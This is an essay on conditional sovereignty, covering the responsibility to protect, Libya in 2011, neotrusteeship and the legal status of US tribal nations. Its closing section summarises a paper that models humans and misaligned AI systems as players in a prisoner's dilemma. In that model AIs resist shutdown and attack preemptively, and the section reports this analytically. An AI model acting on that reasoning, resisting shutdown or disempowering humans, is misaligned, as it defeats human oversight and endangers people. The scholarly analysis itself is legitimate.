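Zimbabwe could walk away from the American health agreement, and even governments that accepted lenders' conditions kept their legal protection from invasion. Since the 1990s, some diplomats and scholars have argued that this protection should also be conditional, and that a government that massacres its people should lose it. In the nineteenth century, European governments attached much broader conditions to the protection.

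### The standard of civilisation

Gerrit Gong reconstructed these conditions in *The Standard of 'Civilization' in International Society* (1984). A country had to protect life, property and trade, especially those of foreigners. It needed an organised government that could defend itself, courts that applied published laws, and permanent diplomatic relations. It also had to observe international law and give up customs that Europeans condemned, such as slavery and polygamy. European powers colonised many of the countries that failed this test. They made others sign treaties that put European residents under their own consuls instead of the local courts.

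Some of these requirements were reasonable, but European governments both set them and decided who had met them. Japan adopted new legal codes, and in 1894 Britain agreed to give up its consular courts there. Japan also defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, so it is hard to tell whether its laws or its army did more for its standing.

The European states that emerged from the Ottoman Empire, from Greece in 1832 to Albania in 1913, also faced conditions. Krasner (2004), in *The Hole in the Whole*, describes how the great powers made minority rights a condition of recognizing them. The powers' concern was partly humanitarian, but Krasner thinks they mainly feared that ethnic conflict in the Balkans would threaten their own security. Romania accepted the condition in 1878 but went on denying citizenship to nearly all its Jews.

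Colonial governments often claimed to rule as trustees for peoples who could not yet govern themselves. The idea began partly as a limit on power. The politician Edmund Burke attacked the East India Company for governing parts of India without regard to the welfare of the people there, according to a Carnegie Council review of William Bain's work on trusteeship. By 1960 most governments no longer accepted trusteeship as a justification for colonial rule.

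### Sovereignty as responsibility

In 1992 the UN Secretary-General appointed Francis Deng, a diplomat from what is now South Sudan, as his representative for internally displaced people, who have fled their homes but not their country. Refugees had a treaty and a UN agency to protect them, but internally displaced people depended on their own government, which had often driven them from their homes and could cite its sovereignty to keep aid workers away. In *Sovereignty as Responsibility* (1996), Deng and four co-authors argued that sovereignty includes a duty to protect and provide for the population, and that a government that fails in this duty must answer to other states as well as to its own people.

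In *Recovering African contestation and innovation in global politics*, Mares (2024) traces this idea to Deng's earlier research on Sudan. British rule had done so little to prepare southerners for government that they got only four junior positions when 800 administrative posts passed to Sudanese. Deng therefore saw building a capable state as a way to overcome the colonial legacy. This counts against the view that Western governments invented the doctrine to suit themselves, although strong states could still use it for their own ends.

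In 2001 a commission set up by Canada turned the idea into a "responsibility to protect". According to the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, the commission gave each state the main responsibility for protecting its own people. Other states had a residual responsibility to protect them if that state was clearly unwilling or unable to do so, or was itself committing atrocities.

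African governments had already written a similar exception into the African Union's founding treaty of 2000. Article 4 keeps the old ban on members interfering in each other's affairs, but Article 4(h) gives the Union as a whole a right to intervene. At the 2005 UN World Summit, heads of government adopted a narrower version of the commission's doctrine in paragraphs 138 and 139 of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome*.

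| | What can trigger the use of force | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 commission | Large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing, actual or expected, including where a state has collapsed | The Security Council, or if it fails to act, the General Assembly or a regional organisation |
| Article 4(h) | War crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity | The African Union's Assembly of heads of state and government |
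| 2005 World Summit | A government "manifestly" fails to protect people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and peaceful means are inadequate | The Security Council, case by case |

The 2005 text leaves the decision to the Council, partly because of the G77's objections, and omits the commission's request that permanent members not use their vetoes in such cases. It is a political commitment and gives no state a new right to use force on its own. The Council could already authorise force under Chapter VII, so the main change was that governments agreed in advance that mass atrocities were not a purely domestic matter.

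Article 4(h) looks more radical, because African governments judge each other without a veto. Lawyers dispute whether the African Union would still need the Security Council's approval, which the UN Charter requires for enforcement by regional organisations. The dispute has hardly mattered in practice, because the Union had never acted on the article as of August 2022, according to Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* (2022).

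The African Union came closest to using Article 4(h) in Burundi. In December 2015, after months of political killings, its Peace and Security Council authorised a force of 5,000 and threatened to invoke the article if the government refused to admit it. President Pierre Nkurunziza said Burundians would fight the troops as invaders. The Union's heads of state met in January and decided not to send the troops without his consent. Many of these leaders had reason to fear a precedent that someone might later use against them.

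An amendment adopted in 2003 would add "a serious threat to legitimate order" to the grounds for intervention. It was not yet in force when the legal scholar Svicevic examined it. This could let the African Union protect a government from its own population, which is nearly the reverse of what Deng intended.

### Decertification, shared sovereignty and neotrusteeship

Some American political scientists wanted to go beyond emergency intervention and change the status of badly governed states. Herbst, who had argued in 1990 that African states might stay weak without the pressure of war, proposed in 1996 that other governments "decertify" states that no longer controlled their territory. The United States already decertified countries that did not cooperate against drug trafficking. Herbst suggested that governments could also recognise breakaway regions that governed themselves, such as Somaliland.

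Decertification could deprive a ruler like Mobutu of the power to borrow in his country's name. But it might also have weakened the legal protection that helped keep the Democratic Republic of the Congo intact during the Rwandan and Ugandan occupation. Somalia would also have been an obvious candidate for decertification, and its later debt relief depended on other governments still treating it as a state.

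Krasner proposed "shared sovereignty" as an arrangement that a weak government could accept. He thought trusteeship would not return openly, because strong states did not want the burden and weak states would reject anything resembling colonialism. Under shared sovereignty, a recognised government signs an agreement giving outsiders authority over part of its administration for an indefinite period. It uses its right to make treaties to give up some of its right to be left alone. *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States* notes that such arrangements do not change a state's legal status.

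One of Krasner's examples is the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which Sierra Leone and the United Nations created by treaty to try crimes committed in the civil war. The UN Secretary-General appointed the prosecutor and most of the judges. In 2012 the court convicted Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, of aiding the rebels. A purely national court would have had great difficulty trying a foreign ex-president.

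Krasner also wanted to apply the idea to oil and mineral revenue. A trust based in a country with reliable courts would hold the money, and the exporting country's government and the World Bank would each appoint half of the trust's directors. Krasner (2005), in *Building Democracy After Conflict*, argued that rulers who could live off aid and exports might still reach lasting agreements with their populations if outsiders shared control.

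Chad had already tried a weaker version. It wanted to export oil through a pipeline across Cameroon, and the oil companies insisted on the World Bank's involvement. A 1998 law committed much of the revenue to social spending and put it in an escrow account. After the oil began to flow, Chad changed the law so it could spend more on security, and in January 2006 the Bank suspended its loans. According to Crisis Group, the government ordered the companies to pay it directly and threatened to stop production. Chad also restored relations with China, whose national oil company entered the country the following year. In 2008 Chad repaid the Bank's loans for the project, and the Bank withdrew.

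Krasner had called this arrangement "anemic" because its foreign advisory group could only make recommendations. He had also argued that such deals last only while each side would lose by breaking them. Chad needed the Bank to get the pipeline built, but needed it much less once the pipeline was finished and oil prices were high. A trust in a foreign country would have been harder to seize, but it is not clear why a government with other offers would agree to one.

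The most ambitious proposal came from Fearon and Laitin (2004), in *Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States*. They argued that powerful states now had more to fear from collapse and misrule abroad than from conquest, but that no single state gained enough from rebuilding a collapsed country to pay for it alone. They used "neotrusteeship" to mean the kind of joint foreign rule already developing in Bosnia, Kosovo and East Timor. Unlike colonial rulers, the foreigners usually sought an international mandate and wanted to leave as soon as possible.

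Fearon and Laitin wanted one powerful state to lead each mission, because they thought the United Nations was too slow and divided to command a war. A new UN body would monitor the lead state. The country being rebuilt would later repay part of the cost from taxes, giving its leaders a reason to build a tax system and its citizens a reason to watch how the money was spent. For some countries, they recommended a transfer "not to full sovereignty" but to a state that international institutions would continue to monitor.

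They acknowledged that strict oversight would make states less willing to volunteer, since a lead state would risk exposing its soldiers' crimes. They therefore accepted that trustees would need some limits on their legal liability. They also warned that a leader kept in power by foreign troops has reason not to build forces that would let those troops go home. The Afghan government's collapse in August 2021, as American troops were leaving after almost twenty years, is consistent with this warning, although corruption and Washington's separate deal with the Taliban also weakened the government.

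### Libya in 2011

In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled since 1969, and rebels took Benghazi, the country's second-largest city. Gaddafi vowed to hunt down his opponents house by house. On 10 March the African Union's Peace and Security Council rejected foreign military intervention, and two days later the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone.

On 17 March the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack, but ruled out a foreign occupation. It had never before authorised force against a functioning government to protect that government's own people. Ten members voted in favour, including South Africa, Nigeria and Gabon. Russia, China, India, Brazil and Germany abstained. The resolution did not mention removing Gaddafi.

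Two days later French aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces outside Benghazi, and the advance on the city stopped. The bombing continued for seven months. In April, Gaddafi accepted an African Union ceasefire plan, but the rebels rejected it because it did not require him to step down. That month the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that their mandate was not to remove him by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. France dropped weapons to the rebels, and in July more than thirty governments recognised the rebel council as Libya's government. Tripoli fell in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck Gaddafi's convoy as he fled Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

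Supporters of the campaign argued that civilians could not be safe while Gaddafi commanded an army. This was reasonable while his forces were besieging and shelling Misrata. It is much less convincing for the last weeks of the war, when the rebels were besieging Sirte and NATO was still bombing Gaddafi's forces.

It is also uncertain whether the first strikes in Libya prevented a massacre. The New Lines Institute's *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum* calls the intervention more preventive than reactive, since killing on the scale that usually justifies humanitarian intervention had not yet happened. In 2016 the British Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee found that the available evidence did not show that Gaddafi would have ordered a massacre in Benghazi. But people might have been killed before better evidence was available. Libya fell into a second civil war in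 2014 and split between rival governments.

The effect on the Security Council was quicker. On 4 October 2011, while NATO was still bombing Libya, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that condemned Syria's violent repression of protests and raised the possibility of later sanctions. The draft did not authorise force, but Russia's ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience. India, Brazil, South Africa and Lebanon abstained.

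Russia had other reasons to protect Syria, which bought its weapons and hosted its naval base. South Africa's abstention is better evidence of a reaction to Libya, because South Africa had voted for the Libyan mandate and now complained that states had exceeded it. But the damage was not permanent. In February 2012 India and South Africa voted for another draft on Syria, which stated that it did not authorise force. Russia and China vetoed that draft too. The war killed hundreds of thousands of people before Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

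### Citizens or wards

Before Libya, the Ugandan scholar Mahmood Mamdani had argued in *The New Humanitarian Order* that the doctrine "turns citizens into wards". Citizens have political rights, including the right to decide together how to govern themselves. People under international protection, much like recipients of charity, have only a claim to survive and cannot hold their protectors to account.

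Mamdani also expected strong states to apply the doctrine selectively. Sovereignty would remain secure in most of the world but not in the countries of Africa and the Middle East that powerful governments called failed or rogue states. He asked who decides which mass killings count as genocide. He noted that the United States, whose invasion of Iraq had set off enormous violence there, accused Sudan of genocide in Darfur.

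Mamdani cited Rwanda as a warning. Belgium governed it after the First World War under the supervision of the League of Nations, and hardened the division between Hutu and Tutsi into an official racial system. Mamdani argued that the League's other colonial powers could not hold Belgium to account without exposing their own methods.

Luke Glanville's *Sovereignty and the Responsibility to Protect* (2014) shows that early modern writers gave rulers duties towards their subjects, and that states firmly established a general right of non-intervention only in the twentieth century. Glanville therefore argues that the responsibility to protect did not break with a long tradition of absolute sovereignty. On this account, the unconditional protection that Mobutu and Amin enjoyed was the historical exception.

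Mamdani agrees that sovereigns always had a duty to protect their people. He mainly objects to letting outsiders enforce it, and Glanville's history cannot settle whether they should, since many of the outsiders who enforced it in the past were building empires.

Mares replies more directly to the point about citizenship, arguing that governments often persecute people by denying that they belong, as Amin did with Ugandan Asians and Myanmar with the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. A doctrine that protected only citizens would let a government escape its duty by taking citizenship away. Mares also cites Kenya as an example of the doctrine working through politics. After the disputed election of December 2007 led to more than a thousand deaths, Kenya's leaders accepted African Union mediation under Kofi Annan and agreed to share power. Annan later said he had been acting on the responsibility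 to protect, though no UN resolution had invoked it.

Kenya's leaders consented, so the case doesn't settle whether states may intervene by force without consent. An unconditional ban on intervention shields rulers like Amin, but allowing exceptions lets strong states judge weak ones. Abuse is less likely if the exceptions cover only a few crimes and many governments must agree, but so is rescue. African leaders had the fairest procedure for judging one another but never used it. When the Security Council acted in Libya, it lost much of the trust that had made the vote possible.

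### Twenty years after the summit

Few governments reject the doctrine openly. In 2021 the UN General Assembly voted 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to debate it every year. The United Nations' *Key documents on the Responsibility to Protect* lists a 2025 anniversary report whose title includes the phrase "20 years of commitment to principled and collective action".

Collective action has been much rarer than the title suggests. In September 2024 a UN fact-finding mission recommended an independent force to protect civilians in Sudan's civil war, and Sudan's government refused. That November Russia vetoed a resolution on protecting Sudanese civilians, arguing that this was the government's responsibility. No international force was present to stop the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army, when they captured El Fasher in Darfur in October 2025 after a siege of about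 eighteen months and killed large numbers of civilians.

In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza, which Israel denied. Two days later the United States vetoed a demand for a ceasefire that the other fourteen members of the Security Council supported. A population's protection under the 2005 text therefore depends partly on whether its government has an ally with veto power.

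The most powerful states can also intervene without using the doctrine. The United States seized Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 without asking the Security Council for authorisation, and described the operation as law enforcement based on American drug charges against him.

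## Tribal nations inside the United States

After American forces seized Maduro, Venezuela could at least protest at the UN Security Council, and many governments supported it. The Cherokee Nation had no comparable forum when Georgia set out to abolish its government in the late 1820s. The Nation's treaties with the United States guaranteed its land, but it could appeal only to American presidents, legislators and judges. Almost two centuries later, the Cherokee Nation and 574 other tribes still have a recognised right to govern themselves, but the far stronger state they live within can legally take that right away.

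Unlike most African states, many tribes were strong when others recognised them. British and early American officials feared them as enemies and wanted them as allies, so they made treaties with them. By 1830 settlers vastly outnumbered the tribes, whose legal status had to survive without the strength that had produced it.

### The Marshall decisions

The Supreme Court defined this status in three cases between 1823 and 1832. In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823), in which no tribe took part, Chief Justice John Marshall had to decide between two claims to the same land. One side relied on sales that the Illinois and Piankeshaw had made to private buyers in 1773 and 1775, while William M'Intosh had a grant from the United States.

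Marshall ruled for M'Intosh. He explained that the European powers, to avoid fighting each other, had agreed that only the one that discovered a region could acquire land from the people living there. The tribes kept a legal right to live on their land and use it, but they could lawfully sell it only to the discovering government or its successor, so they could not get competing offers.

After 1960, international rules protected weak African states from all outsiders, whereas the discovery rule protected the European powers from each other and left each free to deal with the tribes in its own region.

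Marshall did not defend this as just. He wrote that "conquest gives a title which the courts of the conqueror cannot deny". He thought public opinion usually stopped conquerors from oppressing the people they conquered, but that it could not protect the tribes, whom he considered too warlike to absorb or govern. He thus treated their resistance as a reason to give them less protection.

The Cherokees had by then adopted a written constitution modelled on the American one. Georgia wanted their land, where prospectors had found gold, and passed laws that divided the territory among its counties, annulled Cherokee law and barred Cherokees from testifying in most cases involving white people. The Cherokees sued. *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia*, the U.S. Supreme Court's official report of the case, records their complaint that two earlier presidents had promised to protect them by force.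 Andrew Jackson's government told them the president had no power to protect them against Georgia's laws.

Under the Constitution, a foreign state could bring such a case directly to the Supreme Court. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Marshall accepted that the Cherokees were a state but held that they were not a foreign one, because they lived within American borders and had accepted American protection by treaty, and because the Constitution mentions tribes separately from foreign nations. He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared them to a ward under a guardian. He added that other countries would regard any attempt to form a political connection with a tribe as an act of hostility towards the United States. The Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Georgia's laws were valid.

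That question came up again the following year, when the missionary Samuel Worcester appealed. Georgia had sentenced Worcester, a citizen of Vermont, to four years' hard labour for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. He could appeal because he was an American citizen, and the Cherokee Nation hired his lawyers, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*.

In *Worcester v. Georgia*, reprinted by Teaching American History, Marshall now read the discovery rule more narrowly. He argued that an agreement among Europeans could not cancel the rights of people who had never accepted it. One treaty had let Congress manage "all their affairs", but he took this to mean trade. He held that a nation could accept protection without giving up self-government, so Georgia's laws could "have no force" in Cherokee territory. The decision gave tribes a strong legal defence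 against the states but a much weaker one against the federal government.

### Removal

Georgia kept Worcester in prison. Jackson did nothing to help him, although the Court had addressed its judgment to Georgia and had not directly ordered the president to act. Jackson's allies wanted to avoid a conflict with Georgia while South Carolina was threatening to defy federal tariffs, so they arranged a compromise. Georgia repealed the licence law, and in January 1833 Worcester accepted a pardon.

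In 1830 Congress passed a law that let the president offer tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. The law did not authorise him to violate existing treaties, so he needed a new treaty to move the Cherokees. In December 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed one without their government's authority. The Cherokees' principal chief, John Ross, sent the Senate a protest with more than 15,000 names, but the Senate ratified the treaty by one vote more than it needed. In 1838 soldiers began forcing out about 16,000 people. By a common estimate, 4,000 of them died.

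The consent requirement did not protect the Cherokees, because the United States decided whose consent counted, much as the Soviet Union later did in Afghanistan.

### Allotment and plenary power

In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with tribes but left the old ones in force. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the Supreme Court upheld federal jurisdiction over serious crimes between Indians on reservations. The Court turned Marshall's comparison with a guardian into a source of federal authority. It reasoned that the tribes were weak, largely because of how the federal government had treated them, and that this weakness gave the government both the duty and the power to protect them.

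Congress used this authority in 1887 to begin dividing reservations into private farms, a policy called allotment. The head of a family typically received 160 acres, which the government would hold in trust for 25 years, and settlers could buy much of the "surplus" land left over. Many supporters considered themselves friends of the Indians and thought private property would lift Indians out of poverty. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934. Most of the loss was surplus land, but many families also sold their farms or lost them over unpaid taxes once the trust ended.

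The Kiowas and Comanches of present-day Oklahoma had a treaty under which no sale of reservation land was valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners obtained an agreement to sell about 2 million acres for $2 million, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington in *American Constitutionalism*. The tribes soon complained of fraud, and too few men had signed. Congress approved a modified version of the agreement anyway, and a Kiowa chief named Lone Wolf sued.

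Lone Wolf lost his case in the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the judges held that the treaty's signature requirement could not limit Congress's authority over the "care and protection" of the Indians. They refused to examine Congress's motives and presumed it had acted in good faith. This nearly unlimited authority over tribes is known as plenary power. Plains Humanities reports that the ruling set off a rush of further allotment.

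EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* notes that the precedent still stands, although later rulings have limited Congress's power over tribal property. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken in 1877. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

The trust relationship still combines protection with control. States generally can't tax trust land, and a creditor can't easily seize it. But its owners usually need federal approval to sell or lease it, and have trouble borrowing against it. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued the government because it could not account for the money it had collected from trust land for hundreds of thousands of individuals. The government settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion.

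### Termination and the return to self-rule

Congress ended allotment in 1934 and encouraged tribes to set up new governments. In 1953 it reversed course again and resolved to end the special status of tribes as soon as possible. Under this policy, called termination, it withdrew recognition from more than a hundred tribes and bands over the next decade or so. A law passed the same year gave several states jurisdiction over crimes and civil lawsuits on most reservations within their borders, without requiring the tribes' consent.

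The Menominee of Wisconsin had a profitable sawmill, so officials thought the tribe could manage without federal supervision. When termination took effect in 1961, the reservation became a county and had to pay for its own services. The hospital closed, and the company that now held the tribe's land sold lakeside plots to outsiders to raise money. The Menominee campaigned against termination, and Congress restored their status in 1973.

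President Richard Nixon rejected termination in 1970. The Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of 1975 let tribes use federal money to run schools, clinics and other programmes that federal officials had run for them. Congress still decides how much to provide.

### McGirt, Castro-Huerta and Brackeen

By 2020, Oklahoma had treated the reservations in its eastern half as extinct for more than a century. Congress had divided up the land and weakened the tribal governments. Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man convicted of sexual crimes against a child, argued that the state had no right to try him because the crimes took place on the Muscogee (Creek) reservation. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma*, the Supreme Court agreed 5–4, because Congress had never clearly abolished the reservation. Lower courts applied the ruling to several other tribes' reservations, and about 43 percent of the state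 was again treated as "Indian country."

Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, argued against the McGirt ruling in The Wall Street Journal's *Nearly Imposed Anarchy on Oklahoma* (2026). He said federal prosecutors had too few staff, tribal courts could impose only short sentences, and old convictions were now in doubt. His concern about staffing was reasonable, but Oklahoma's highest criminal court had largely dealt with the old convictions in 2021 by refusing to reopen those that were already final. Tribal courts also took on much more work. The Choctaw courts' caseload has grown by 1,000 percent, according to KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026).

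In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the Court gave some of this power back to the state, again by five to four. It held that states may prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians in Indian country. The New Republic's *Neil Gorsuch Couldn’t Save Tribal Sovereignty From His Conservative Colleagues’ Wrath* reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the *McGirt* opinion, accused his colleagues of wilting where Marshall's Court had stood firm. The main change since 2020 was that Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg after her death, which was enough to shift the boundary of tribal authority.

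In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a 1978 law that gives Native families and tribes priority when Native children are placed for adoption or foster care. Congress had passed the law after surveys found that agencies had removed at least a quarter of Native children from their families. The Court ruled, by seven votes to two, that Congress could protect Native children in this way under its broad power over Indian affairs, the same power that had let it break the Kiowas' treaty. The Court did not decide whether the law discriminates by race, because it held that the challengers were not entitled to raise that question.

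Disputes over *McGirt* continue. In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review an Oklahoma decision that a Muscogee citizen who lived on the reservation and worked for the tribe owed state income tax (KGOU, *U.S. Supreme Court won't hear 'Stroble' Oklahoma income tax case*, 2026). The state also began ticketing tribal citizens who hunted or fished without a state licence. A federal judge has allowed the tribes' lawsuits over the ticketing to proceed (Law360, *Okla. Tribes' Hunting Rights Suits Can Fire Away, Judge Says*). An appeals court was due to hear arguments in November 2026 about whether the Osage reservation still exists (Pablo, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*, 2026).

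### The Lumbee

The Lumbee of North Carolina first asked Congress for recognition in 1888 (Delia, 2026, *The Lumbee Tribe is finally federally recognized*). Congress acknowledged them in 1956, during the termination period, but denied them the usual benefits. From 1974 the House passed recognition bills nine times, and each failed in the Senate (EIN Presswire, *Governor Stein Celebrates Federal Recognition of the Lumbee Tribe*). Some recognised tribes, including the Eastern Band of Cherokee, opposed the bills because they doubted the Lumbee's claim to descend from a historical tribe.

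In December 2025 President Trump signed a law giving the Lumbee full recognition, as he had promised in his 2024 campaign. The Department of the Interior's *Lumbee Tribe added to official list of Federally Recognized Tribes* (2026) gives the new total as 575 tribes. The Lumbee's history had not changed much since 1974. They had more than 68,000 members in a closely contested state, and both presidential candidates in 2024 had supported them, so votes probably explain the timing better than new evidence about their origins.

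Attendance at the tribe's cultural classes has doubled since then, according to *Federal Recognition Brings Renewed Interest in Lumbee Culture* (Perez-Moreno, 2026). Material gains may take longer. *The Newest Federally Recognized Tribe Wants Better Healthcare* (Jones, 2026) reports that most members live in Robeson County, where health disparities are among the worst in the country, and that the tribe may have to tackle them largely on its own.

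### Does self-rule make tribes better off?

The sociologist Stephen Cornell and the economist Joseph Kalt began comparing reservations in the 1980s to find out why some were doing much better than others. They concluded that natural resources and education mattered less than whether a tribe made its own decisions and had institutions to support those decisions, such as courts that elected leaders could not control. Among tribes with large forests, timber operations became more productive and got better prices as tribal employees replaced federal ones.

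They also thought institutions had to fit a tribe's own ideas about authority. The White Mountain Apache of Arizona and the Oglala Sioux of South Dakota had similar constitutions that concentrated power in elected leaders, a model federal officials had encouraged in the 1930s. The Apache, who had a tradition of strong leaders, did fairly well. The Sioux traditionally divided power among many groups, and their government was unstable.

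These comparisons are suggestive, but they cover only a few tribes. Tribes that are already well organised are also more likely to take over their forests, so some of the benefit may come from good organisation rather than self-rule.

The economists Terry Anderson and Dominic Parker got around this problem by using the 1953 law on state jurisdiction, because Congress had imposed that law on most of the tribes it affected. In 2008 they reported that incomes had grown significantly faster between 1969 and 1999 on reservations under state courts than on reservations where tribal courts heard such cases. They argued that outsiders were more willing to lend and invest where a state court would enforce their contracts, because a tribal government that can change its own courts has trouble making promises that lenders will believe.

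Congress did not choose the states at random, though. They included California and Wisconsin, which offered more economic opportunities than the Dakotas. Anderson and Parker tried to correct for this, but corrections like this are rarely complete. State jurisdiction may also have had drawbacks. In 2014 Valentina Dimitrova-Grajzl and her colleagues found that crime had increased where the law applied, possibly because the states received no extra money for policing.

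The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because Cornell and Kalt also found that tribes did better when courts were independent of politicians. An outsider signing a contract needs a judge who is independent of the other party, and a tribe can provide one or rely on the state's. Relying on the state may be quicker, but it gives authority to governments that have often been hostile to tribes.

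### What kept the status alive

In 1900 only about 250,000 Native Americans were left in the United States, and they could not have resisted the federal government by force. Their treaties helped preserve their status because the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law. Congress could override a treaty, but judges increasingly required it to do so in plain words. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that the Menominee had kept their hunting and fishing rights through termination, because Congress had not clearly ended those rights. *McGirt* rested on much the same reasoning, so tribes kept part of what they have because Congress never finished taking it away.

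Courts could do little unless someone brought a case, and organised tribes repeatedly did. In 1944 tribal leaders founded the National Congress of American Indians, which later led the opposition to termination. Other Americans' views also changed. A government-commissioned report criticising federal policy in 1928 helped to end allotment, and the civil rights movement made termination harder to defend.

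It is hard to tell which of these mattered most. The gains also came after settlers had taken most of the land they wanted, so the majority often gave up little by restoring self-government. But the treaties still had some force when honouring them meant giving up more. In 1974, a federal judge in Washington State ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes to about half of the harvestable salmon in their traditional fishing areas. State officials and fishermen resisted, and federal courts had to take over much of the fishery's management. The Supreme Court largely upheld the ruling in 1979.

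The status survived, but it often failed to protect the people who held it. The government took most of their land and sent Native children to boarding schools that tried to erase their languages and religions. A federal investigation confirmed in 2024 that at least 973 children had died at the schools.

### Compared with negative sovereignty

Ending Zaire's statehood would have required many governments to withdraw recognition. Congress alone can end a tribe's federal status by an ordinary law, as it did to the Menominee. It can restore that status just as easily, but doing so did not automatically return the lakeside plots to the Menominee.

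A recognised state can seek allies among other states, whereas a tribe has to appeal mainly to institutions of the country that holds power over it. In 1923 Deskaheh, a Haudenosaunee leader from Canada, asked the League of Nations to hear his people's case for self-government. A few small states supported him, but Britain helped keep the case off the agenda. In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples, which is not a binding treaty. The United States voted against it but endorsed it three years later.

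Domestic appeal has some advantages. The tribes in Washington State had federal courts to enforce the judgment they won, whereas Nicaragua could not enforce its judgment against the United States. Native Americans have also been citizens since 1924 and can vote, although some states kept them from doing so for decades. Even this protection depends on the majority's judges. In May 2026 the Supreme Court ordered a lower court to reconsider a voting rights case brought by two North Dakota tribes, after a separate ruling had made such cases much harder to win (Associated Press, *Supreme Court sends closely watched Native American voting rights decision back*, 2026).

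Tribes also retain fewer powers than independent states. Mobutu could invite foreign troops and sell Zaire's copper to any buyer. A tribe has no army or independent foreign policy, and since 1978 it has generally been unable to prosecute non-Indians without Congress's permission. It can still make laws, run courts, levy taxes and decide who is a member.

A tribal government's power to decide who belongs can shield it from people with a claim against it. After the Civil War, the Muscogee promised by treaty to give equal rights to the people they had enslaved, but in 1979 they adopted a constitution that excluded many of those people's descendants. Law360's *Muscogee Chief Says Court Can't Grant Freedmen Citizenship* reports that in October 2026 the nation's chief asked a federal court to dismiss a suit by descendants seeking citizenship. He argued that they could obtain it only through the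 nation's own constitutional and legislative process.

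## Proposals for a protected human status among AI systems

Tribal governments have survived inside a far stronger society partly because American courts and voters sometimes restrained it. Humans among much more capable AI systems would need some comparable restraint, and a few recent works in law and economics discuss where it could come from. Most rely on the AI systems' own interests rather than on a rule that protects humans.

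### The case for giving AI systems rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights to make humans safer. They focus mainly on moderately powerful, misaligned systems. These systems pursue goals people do not want and might defeat humans, but could not be sure of winning.

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. The developer can switch it off or retrain it, and has good reason to do so if the system spends time on its own goals. The system has reason to resist, because it cannot pursue those goals after a shutdown. Governments would almost certainly side with the developer, so a system that resisted should expect a much larger fight. Salib and Goldstein conclude that each side would do best to strike decisively before the other does.

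They model this as a game with two players, humans and AIs. Each can ignore or attack the other. An attack is any attempt to disempower the other side permanently, including a shutdown. Each cell below lists the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting and nothing otherwise. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening AIs with legal penalties would not help, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose.

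The numbers are only illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a different game might fit better. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. A more serious limitation is that the model has only two players, whereas weak African states depended heavily on third parties, such as the neighbours who condemned an invasion or the foreign governments that sent troops to Shaba.

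### Why a bare right not to be harmed does little

One remedy would be to give AI systems a right against needless deletion or changes to their goals. This right would resemble negative sovereignty, since it would only protect its holder from the worst treatment. Humans could still make AIs work almost entirely for human purposes, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation. But the penalty for violating the right would make obedience somewhat better for the AIs.

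| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

AIs now get more from obeying than from fighting when humans exploit them, and humans get more from exploiting obedient AIs than from leaving them alone. The result is peace, but only while the exploitation continues. If humans left the AIs alone, the AIs could get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking.

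This peace also depends on the payoffs assumed. The AIs must get more than 1,000 from obeying and humans must keep more than 3,000, which is possible when the two sides have 5,000 to divide. But if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999, no division can satisfy both conditions, and the right cannot prevent a war.

The other difficulty is making the rights credible. Salib and Goldstein describe rights of this kind as "roughly zero sum", since whatever the AIs gain is something humans could otherwise have taken. Humans would always be tempted to cut the rights back, and the AIs would know it. If humans also expected the AIs to grow stronger, they would have a reason to attack while they could still win.

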